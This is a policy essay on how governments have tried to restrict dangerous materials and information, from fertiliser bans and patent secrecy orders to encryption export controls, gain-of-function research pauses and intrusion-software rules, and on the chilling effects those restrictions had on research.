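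Ammonium nitrate is a common nitrogen fertiliser and the main component of most industrial explosives. Afghanistan, China, Colombia, the Philippines and Turkey have banned its sale as a fertiliser, according to IHS Markit's *Ammonium Nitrate* (2019).

Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in January 2010, when the Taliban were using it in roadside bombs. AgriBusiness Global's *Afghanistan Bans Ammonium Nitrate Fertilizer* reported that President Hamid Karzai had banned its use, production, storage, purchase and sale, and that farmers had one month to hand in their stocks or face prosecution. Foreign troops had already been searching for the fertiliser for a year. *Afghanistan Bans Explosive Fertilizer* (2010), from the military news site StrategyPage, reports that the troops paid farmers twice what it had cost them, and that many handed it over willingly. Buying it back was a sensible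 way to deal with stocks already sold, though a standing offer at double the price also rewards anyone who brings more in.

By December 2011 StrategyPage considered the ban a failure. It estimated that the bombers needed only about 600 kilograms a day, or roughly 220 tonnes a year (about eleven lorry-loads), and smugglers already working the border with Pakistan had no trouble supplying that. Only two factories in Pakistan made the fertiliser, but they were outside the ban's jurisdiction. They already sold a version with an additive meant to make it less explosive, but the bomb makers had found a way around that.

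The estimate is rough, but its logic is sound. A farmer deciding whether to break the law weighs the banned fertiliser against a legal alternative, while a bomber will pay far more for a few bags. A ban can therefore remove most of a chemical from a country and still leave bombers with all they need.

The government offered farmers other fertilisers at a similar cost, but farmers disliked them. Nobody seems to have measured how the ban affected harvests, so it is impossible to say whether even a modest reduction in bombing would have justified the ban.

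Britain's experience lasted longer. *Precursor Chemicals Used to Make Homemade Explosives*, a chapter in a 2018 review by the US National Academies, describes it. In the early 1970s the Provisional IRA was bombing Northern Ireland with stolen commercial explosives. The government tightened control of those, and then of a farm chemical that the IRA used instead. The IRA moved on to fertiliser and to bigger bombs, which it had to deliver by vehicle. In 1972 the government banned possession of strong ammonium nitrate fertiliser, and farmers switched to a weaker kind that had passed tests.

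The bomb makers found substitutes again. The National Academies conclude that the ban had "some limited effect", since it slowed bomb-making and stopped the least skilled. But in the 1990s the IRA still carried out four major bombings in London and Manchester with home-made explosives. The Taliban later adapted in much the same way, but in years rather than decades. Each new cutoff may therefore delay bomb makers for less time than the last.

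*Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (National Academies, 2018) recommends that governments deal with many chemicals together, because bomb makers switch to another when one is controlled. The panel saw retail sales, especially online, as the biggest gap in controls. It compared bans, licences, registers of purchases, and better training and reporting without new restrictions. To spare farms and industry, it considered new controls only for non-commercial buyers. European countries had tried bans, licences and registers, and early evidence suggested that these reduced the amount of the chemicals on sale and helped investigators, but placed some burden on industry and users.

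The panel also warned against "action bias during and after crises" and recommended that governments do their analysis before an attack. A ban that a government designs in a few days is hard to reconcile with that advice. A register of purchases takes longer to set up, but farmers can still buy fertiliser and the police can identify buyers.

### Foreign-made drones

American officials took a much gentler approach to drones in December 2025. On 21 December a group of national security agencies told the FCC that foreign-made drones posed an unacceptable risk, because someone could use them for attacks, spying or stealing data. They also said that dependence on foreign drones weakened American manufacturers. The next day the FCC put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List of dangerous communications equipment. The law allows the FCC to add equipment to that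 list only after such a finding.

Most wireless devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and devices on the list cannot get new approvals. FCC (2025) stressed that the decision applied only to new models. Owners could keep flying their drones, and shops could keep importing and selling models that were already approved.

The FCC therefore avoided most of the problems that defeated the fertiliser bans. It did not have to find anybody's drone or compensate anyone, and it relied on an approval that manufacturers already needed. But the decision left all existing foreign-made drones in use, even though the agencies had described them as dangerous. Unlike the 1995 seizures, it had almost no effect on the first day, but its effect grows each year as drones wear out and approved models become obsolete. It therefore addresses long-term dependence better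 than the threat of an imminent attack.

Drones that are already approved could also become unavailable. Inman, Roberson and colleagues (2025) point out in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List* that even minor changes to a device often require a new approval, so a manufacturer that has to replace a discontinued part may be unable to keep selling the drone. They also wrote that a listing "might not immediately affect" existing approvals, which does not guarantee that those approvals will remain valid.

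The listing surprised the industry, and its breadth left many questions open, according to Mondaq's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones*. On 7 January 2026, the FCC answered some of them and issued exemptions. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components* (2026) explains that drones and components on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list of vetted products are exempt until 1 January 2027.

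The FCC has since used the same list against other kinds of equipment. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* notes that the list now includes routers, power inverters and advanced robots, though only the entry for drones explicitly covers components. A foreign company can therefore lose access to the American market for a single part, such as a flight controller, even if an American company builds the rest of the drone.

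## Cutting off information: inventions, weapon designs and encryption

The FCC can wait for foreign-made drones to wear out, but published designs remain usable, so officials try to suppress technical information before it spreads. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets them do this immediately for patent applications, and the Atomic Energy Act does the same for nuclear weapons information. Both laws apply even to people who have never worked for the government. The government has also used arms export rules against gun designs and encryption software that thousands of people already had.

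### Secrecy orders on patent applications

An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it. That description can be more sensitive than the product. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) gives the example of a wartime paint that let Navy ships stay at sea for 18 months without slowing down. The Navy's patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and they would not soon work out how to make it, but that a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story".

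Patent Office staff compare each application with lists of sensitive subjects from the defence agencies, and show the agencies any that match. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The order also binds anyone else who knows of the invention. Anyone who wilfully breaks it can be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years, and the inventor can lose the patent.

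Inventors can't easily tell in advance whether they risk a secrecy order, because the lists of sensitive technologies are secret. The most recent list the public can read dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). Most orders come as no surprise, though. In fiscal 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already had security markings when they arrived, mostly from the government and its contractors.

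A secrecy order on a patent application lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. President Truman's declaration of emergency in 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979, when the agencies renewed 3,300 of them. Some orders stay in force after declassification. The Air Force declassified a set of radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the order on the patent application lasted until 1975.

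*Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's table of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The office issued 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and cancelled 40. None of the new orders applied to private inventors, compared with 25 the previous year. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives a later total of 6,543, with 18 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

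An inventor who objects must first petition to have the order removed and can then appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Between 1958 and 1980, only three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and the government cancelled each order before the secretary ruled. It also cancelled the order that Legion challenged in its lawsuit over the Anthropic models before the court ruled. Nestor argues that inventors cannot test whether the orders violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because they lose their standing to sue once an order is cancelled. She proposes that the law preserve their standing.

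Compensation is also hard to get. Inventors may claim it once the Patent Office decides that it would otherwise grant the patent. From 1945 to 1980 the Defense Department received only 29 claims, although the military's patent board requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders over roughly the same period. Defence agencies held that an inventor who meant to sell only to the government lost nothing if the government didn't buy. Other inventors had to prove the market value of inventions they were not allowed to describe to buyers.

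David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, was close to a deal with the United Mine Workers when he received an order in March 1956. The union lost interest. The government lifted the order after a year and never told him which agency had wanted it.

The Act also applies only to people who seek a patent, so anyone who publishes an invention in a journal instead avoids it. Nestor thinks a 2013 change to patent law widened this gap by giving inventors more freedom to disclose an invention first and file later.

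### The cipher device and the voice scrambler

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had already shared his work when he received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978. He had designed a device that encrypted computer data, and his university's patent foundation had applied for a patent in October 1977. The NSA had requested the order, which included no explanation of why the device was dangerous, how long the order would last or how to appeal.

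Davida could not realistically obey the order. He first heard about it in a telephone call, while several students who were waiting to see him listened. His department may have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. The order required him to name everyone who had received the report, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it himself.

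The *Milwaukee Sentinel* reported the story, and newspapers across the country picked it up. A one-paragraph notice cancelled the order on 15 June, eight weeks after it arrived. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error. A middle-ranking employee had been able to request it without anyone else's involvement. A review Inman later set up found that the material had already appeared in print.

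Inman personally approved the other order, which covered a voice scrambler called the Phasorphone. Carl Nicolai and his partners had designed it for citizens' band radios and telephones. Time reported that it cost about $100, far less than rival devices, and that the inventors had refused the NSA's offers of research contracts and consulting work. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, several companies were interested in the product when the order arrived in April 1978, with no explanation of who had asked for it.

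The NSA's internal history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), shows that the agency's research and communications security staff both opposed an order on the scrambler, while the staff who intercepted foreign communications wanted one. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that the device used well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door", but Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the government lifted the order on 11 October.

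The inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that their publicity campaign had turned the order into an advertisement, because buyers would assume that anything the NSA wanted to suppress must work.

These two cases are weak evidence of how secrecy orders usually turn out. Both inventors went to the press, and both inventions relied on material that was already public. Orders that work get no such publicity, because the inventors quietly obey them.

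### The hydrogen bomb article

Nuclear weapons information can be secret without a government order. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on making or using nuclear weapons and producing their fuel, except what the government has decided to release. Anything that fits this definition is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. Lawyers call such information "born classified". In March 1979, the lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government therefore did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

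Goodale was writing about a lawsuit against *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, had used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. The government offered to rewrite his article without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication, and on 26 March he extended the ban until a full trial.

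The government argued that the article would help other countries build the bomb. Its case centred on three design concepts that Morland described: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. The magazine replied that Morland had never had access to secrets, and that the public could not debate nuclear weapons properly if officials alone decided what it could know. The magazine could also rely on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The court held that the government faces a heavy burden to justify a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens.

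In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He also saw no reason why readers needed the technical details to debate policy. He weighed a delay to one article against a small chance of enormous harm, and wrote that a wrong decision "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*).

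The ban didn't keep the information secret, which weakens that reasoning. In May a researcher found reports containing much of the same material on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the ban, arguing that the three concepts were "already in the public domain", and he refused.

Meanwhile, the publicity had prompted amateurs to work out the secret themselves. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September 1979, and the government announced the next day that it would drop the case. An appeals court that had heard arguments a few days earlier never ruled.

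The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. Under a settlement in September 1980, the government promised not to prosecute anyone and released about 95 per cent of the secret court papers. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren refused to remove his orders from the record. No higher court has decided whether the government can punish a private citizen for publishing information that was "born classified".

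There is little evidence of the harm Warren feared. Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. Since 1979, only India and North Korea have claimed to join them, in 1998 and 2017, and experts doubt India's claim. The article may still have helped someone, but this history suggests that learning the general idea was never the main obstacle. A country also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and years of engineering and testing.

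### Printable guns

Most of the work of making a gun that can be printed at home is designing it. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. Within days the State Department wrote to Wilson that the files might be arms data subject to export controls, and that he should remove them from public access until it had decided. If they were, posting them online would count as exporting them, because foreigners could download them.

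Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in about two days. Copies stayed on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay, whose operators had no reason to obey an American official. The letter stopped one website from distributing the files, but it probably also drew attention to them from people who had never heard of the gun. Existing copies would likewise limit any order to withdraw an open-weight AI model, although model files are far larger and few people have computers that can run the biggest ones.

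The department took about two years to decide that export rules covered some of the files. Wilson sued in 2015. Courts refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, reasoning that the government could not undo publication, whereas Wilson could publish later if he won. That is a good argument for keeping secret information secret, but these files had already been freely available for two years.

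In 2018 the Trump administration agreed in a settlement to let Wilson publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement the day before it was due to take effect. The government later moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules normally exempt published information, so the department wrote an exception for files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. The exception survived in court and took effect in 2021. The government can therefore remove a category of published information from the general exemption, although foreign websites can ignore the change.

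In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop making files for 3D-printed guns available to the state's residents, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). The state then made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The group argued that this violated its freedom of speech.

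The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously dismissed *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) on 12 February. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains the court's five-factor test for deciding when computer code counts as protected speech. Code can qualify but does not do so automatically, and the judges found that Defense Distributed had not given enough facts to show that its files expressed anything. The Second Amendment Foundation, which sued alongside the company, complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the ruling rested largely on technicalities. In April the court refused to rehear the case, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026), and in August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it.

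Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* defends the state's law by arguing that without it anyone could download and print a gun with no background check or proof of age. A determined person can still do that, but the law may keep the design files off the best-known sites, and it gives prosecutors an offense to charge.

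### Encryption as a munition

The NSA lost the argument over Davida and Nicolai, but the government still controlled exports of encryption software. The software was on the same list as tanks and missiles, and sending it abroad required a State Department licence. These controls were a standing restriction rather than a sudden cutoff, but they are the longest American attempt to limit who can use published technical knowledge.

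Officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman, whose views the House Committee on Government Operations published in 1980, thought this did not justify weakening encryption. He cited an estimate that the NSA could decode only about 4 per cent of what it intercepted, mostly from poorer countries that were already improving their ciphers. The United States was the most computerised country in the world, so it had the most to lose from weak encryption.

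In the early 1990s the government generally let companies export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A computer testing a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in a little over two years, and every 128-bit key in about 10²² years. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers.

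The rules treated printed text differently from software, which made them easy to evade. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained working source code, but then refused to allow the export of a floppy disk with the same code. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years without charging him. In 1997 PGP's supporters printed the source code of a new version in books totaling more than 6,000 pages, exported them legally, and had volunteers in Europe scan them back into a computer.

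Foreign companies also sold encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. American firms could either make a separate weak version for export, as the browser company Netscape did, or sell the weak version to everyone.

The export controls on encryption were partly effective. Spies and criminals who wanted strong encryption could get it, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and for years that was weak. An intelligence agency can learn a great deal from people who never change the default settings. However, foreign criminals could read the same messages. In 2015, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring export-strength keys, researchers found that an attacker could still force many browsers and websites to use them.

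The controls were legally vulnerable because they applied to ideas as well as products. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code is speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to justify a refusal in court. These criticisms largely apply to "is informed" letters too, and researchers raised similar objections when regulators tried to control intrusion software in the 2010s.

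*Bernstein v. United States* did not become a precedent. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. The government had already been loosening its export controls for three years. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed 56-bit exports from companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. Commerce dropped that condition in 1998, a few months after campaigners had built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the department allowed exports of retail products of any strength after a single review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government.

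Industry lobbying and the growth of online shopping probably did more than the lawsuit to loosen export controls on encryption. Even the NSA came to support looser controls in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). The agency is also responsible for protecting American communications, and weak encryption in exported products had made that harder.

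### What a delay is worth

In 1946 senators drafting the first Atomic Energy Act accepted that other countries would discover what American scientists knew. Their report said that secrecy gave "a certain temporary protection" that weakened every day. Officials should therefore ask how long a secret will last. That depends mostly on how many people could work it out or leak it.

Suppose that *n* separate groups could each reproduce and publish a piece of information, and that each has a 10 per cent chance a year of doing so. The expected wait before the first publication is roughly 1 / (0.1 × *n*) years, which is five years for two groups and about 18 days for 200. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why an order that makes sense for a specialised weapon component is nearly useless for software, which far more groups could reproduce. An order can also shorten the wait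 by making people curious, as the order against *The Progressive* did with Hansen.

The best example of a useful delay comes from early nuclear physics. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish their finding that very pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed an already small German programme. But only a handful of laboratories in the world could have made the measurement, and a delay of a few years was enough to matter.

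In April 1940, American scientists agreed to stop publishing any work that might help Germany. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals and noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had all stopped publishing in them. He guessed that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. Soviet spies were already reporting on the British project, so Flyorov's letter was only one reason the Soviet programme began that year.

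A secrecy order on a new patent application is less noticeable than the withdrawal of something people are already reading or using. The Patent Office normally keeps applications confidential at first, so outsiders cannot see that one is missing.

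## Chilling effects on research and on reporting flaws

Scientists working close to a restricted subject may drop a project or turn away foreign partners, and someone who finds a dangerous flaw may decide it is safer to say nothing. These effects are hard to study because nobody records most of the decisions. The best evidence comes from biology, where the United States tightened its laws on dangerous germs after the anthrax letters of 2001 and abruptly stopped funding some virus experiments in 2014.

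### Why people outside a restriction hold back

Laboratories have to spend money finding out whether a rule covers them, even when it doesn't. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, asked researchers, safety staff, public health laboratories and companies about American biosecurity rules. They point out that the cost of a review policy depends on how many proposals an institution has to check, even if few are covered. Long reviews can push scientists towards unregulated subjects. Many institutions also saved money on background checks by giving fewer staff access to dangerous germs and inviting fewer visiting scientists, so they trained fewer people. Some gave up the work altogether, although the country would need such laboratories in an epidemic or a biological attack.

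Criminal penalties add to researchers' caution. Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, anyone who knowingly possesses a germ or toxin without a peaceful purpose that justifies its type and quantity faces up to ten years in prison. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported fear among prominent American biologists after the first prosecutions.

One of those prosecutions began in January 2003, when Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents arrived, and Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 other counts. Most concerned payments for clinical research, and three concerned plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export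 licence. He went to prison for two years. Investigators might never have looked at his accounts if he had not reported the missing vials.

The case did not silence laboratories completely, probably because the law required them to report. Between 2004 and 2010 they sent the government 727 reports of lost or accidentally released germs and toxins (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*). None involved a theft. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

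Researchers try to measure a chilling effect by comparing a restricted field before and after a new rule with a similar unrestricted field. Good comparisons are hard to find because the event that prompts a rule usually changes the restricted field's funding too, and scientists in the similar field may also have been frightened. Abandoned experiments leave no publications to count. Surveys mostly reach people who stayed, who have a reason to exaggerate the burden of paperwork. Berger and colleagues found little or no quantitative data on lost staff or lost knowledge and did not attempt an estimate.

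### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. Congress responded with the PATRIOT Act and a second law in 2002, which restricted who could handle "select agents", a list of the germs and toxins officials considered most dangerous. Laboratories had to register, and their staff had to pass security checks. The government expected the new rules to cost more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 each in the first year, according to Brickley, in *Sweeping controls on select agents*.

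Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study of the laws' effects in 2010. They collected the papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, and tracked who wrote them, with whom, and with how much federal funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not regulate.

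Papers on anthrax and Ebola increased markedly after 2002, but funding increased faster. Morse gives the number of papers per million dollars of funding. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

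Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of research rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even that probably overstates the effect of the rules. The main federal institute for infectious disease research had $270 million for bioterrorism work in fiscal 2002 and at least $1.5 billion the next year, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. A field cannot immediately turn more than five times the money into five times the papers, because it first has to build secure laboratories and train people. Research on *Klebsiella* had no such boom, so the comparison cannot show how the boom alone would have affected the cost of a paper. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research or the rising price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories.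 He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps to run the rules, but the objection is a good one.

The scientists' accounts suggest that the rules caused at least part of the extra cost. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman described researchers who spent research money on guards, walls and security cameras. Some said their work took twice as long. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter the lower-security laboratory where they trained. Some of that delay came from the Army's own rules, which were stricter than the law.

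Several feared effects did not appear, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). There was no mass exodus of scientists, collaboration among American institutions did not decline, and research did not shrink to a few dominant laboratories. New scientists entered the two regulated fields at a higher rate than they entered *Klebsiella* research. Many soon left, but they may have been students who finished their degrees.

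The clearest sign of a chilling effect was in work with foreign partners. American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola but fewer on anthrax. The drop came in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, where the strictest rules did not apply. American scientists may have avoided foreign partners on anything connected with anthrax, or foreign partners may have avoided them. But American anthrax research was also growing quickly with domestic money, so it may have needed less outside help.

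The survey evidence is also mixed. In 2004 and 2005, just over a fifth of surveyed select agent researchers said that the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40 per cent had spent research funds on security. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these agents, although many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Other scientists suggested that many curators had destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them. Nobody has counted the lost collections, and some would probably have closed anyway for lack of money.

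The rules at first treated all listed germs alike, so they also slowed work on diseases that few people would choose as weapons. Wilkie reported in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* that security clearance had halted research on Valley Fever, a lung infection that strikes about 50,000 people a year. In 2010 President Barack Obama ordered agencies to identify the most dangerous agents for the strictest security, and the agencies chose 13.

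### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

The select agent laws slowed research, but the 2014 pause stopped some of it. "Gain of function" originally meant any change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, but in policy debates it usually means making a germ more dangerous or easier to spread. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Flu researchers then agreed to suspend such work for 60 days, and the suspension lasted a year.

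The government acted after a different set of events in 2014, when federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that none of the accidents involved engineered pandemic viruses.

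The pause halted 21 projects, according to *New York Times* figures cited in TheBlaze (2017). Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, and ten projects received exemptions, five on flu and five on MERS. The exemption of almost half the projects suggests either that the pause was too broad or that officials granted exemptions generously. The pause did not legally bind private research, though the government asked all scientists to observe it voluntarily.

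CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* quotes Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two bird flu studies. He said his group had kept looking for mutations that help bird flu viruses multiply in mammals, using a method without live virus, and planned to propose live-virus tests once the pause ended. The virologist Paul Duprex described colleagues whose work was on hold and the time scientists spent justifying themselves. Nobody knows whether the stalled experiments would have taught scientists much.

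The pause lasted until 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a permanent review of experiments likely to create a germ that could both spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. A panel from across the department would check, among other things, that the germ was a credible source of a future pandemic, that no safer method could answer the question and that the benefits justified the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought the test for safer methods was too weak. He argued that if a scientist asks whether one particular strain can become contagious, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always pass that test.

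Few of the paused projects resumed. According to HHS, two had passed scientific review in 2013 and used their funding for other work during the pause. HHS approved both, with changes, after its own review, and they received the money for the paused experiments in 2019, almost five years after the pause began. The other unexempted projects never went through the new process. They may have ended, changed direction or fallen outside its narrower definition.

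Epstein found that HHS reviewed only four projects in seven years, which surprised people who had helped to write the policy. Yet in another team's survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create germs covered by the policy. Some of them may have thought the definition covered much more than it did. If they understood it correctly, most of the dangerous research was escaping review. A misunderstanding would probably cause chilling effects, because scientists might avoid work that nobody had restricted.

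### The 2025 order

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump told agencies to replace it within 120 days. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also directed them to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". It described this as work that could have "significant societal consequences" and gave a list of outcomes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, however, it was unclear how the old categories would fit the new ones.

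The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued instructions two days later. That summer the journal *Nature* reported that the agency had suspended dozens of studies of disease-causing germs, including some on tuberculosis. The 2014 pause had covered three named types of virus, but in 2025 scientists working on almost any infectious disease could reasonably wonder whether their studies would be suspended too.

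The replacement was almost eleven months late. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026 and published it on 28 July. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, defined as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties. It also restricts some research abroad. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that all life sciences research now faces closer review and reporting, with independent assessments of some projects.

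According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the policy now considers what an experiment could lead to instead of depending on a short list of germs. This avoids a weakness of lists, since a scientist can start with a harmless germ that isn't on one and make it dangerous. It also makes it harder for researchers to predict whether the rule will cover their work, because they can easily look up a germ's name but have to guess the result of an experiment nobody has done.

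The policy is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects. Its main results so far are the suspensions of 2025 and a wait of nearly 15 months for a final definition. Later studies will also struggle to find a comparison group, because the review now covers all of the life sciences.

### Export controls on hacking tools

In the 2010s, security researchers got officials to narrow an unclear export restriction. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 it added "intrusion software" to its control list, defined as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make a program follow outside instructions. Negotiators had in mind companies such as Italy's Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

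The controls exempted the intrusion software itself, partly so that people whose laptops were infected would not break the law by travelling. They covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, and the know-how for developing it. But a good report of a security flaw can contain the same know-how. A researcher who wants a company to take a flaw seriously often writes an exploit to prove that an attacker could use the flaw, and explains how the exploit works.

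On 20 May 2015, BIS published a draft rule to carry out the American side. It would have required a licence to export these items anywhere except Canada. Because of the deemed export rule, some conversations between colleagues in the same American office would have needed one too. Google told BIS that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Critics also pointed out that because published information was exempt, a researcher could post an exploit online, where criminals could read it, but might need a licence to describe it privately to the foreign company that could fix the flaw.

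BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and agreed to rewrite the rule. The objections were predictions by people who would have had to comply, but some researchers did hold back in countries that had already adopted the controls. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a conference contest in Tokyo where hackers win prizes for breaking into phones and hand over the flaws for repair. It said it could not easily get licences in time, and the conference's organiser said the company had spent more than $1 million on legal advice. Grant Willcox, a British student, left exploits out of the published version of his dissertation, partly because of the controls and partly because of his university's ethics rules. The contest returned to Tokyo the following year, which suggests that companies can adapt to such rules if they can afford legal advice.

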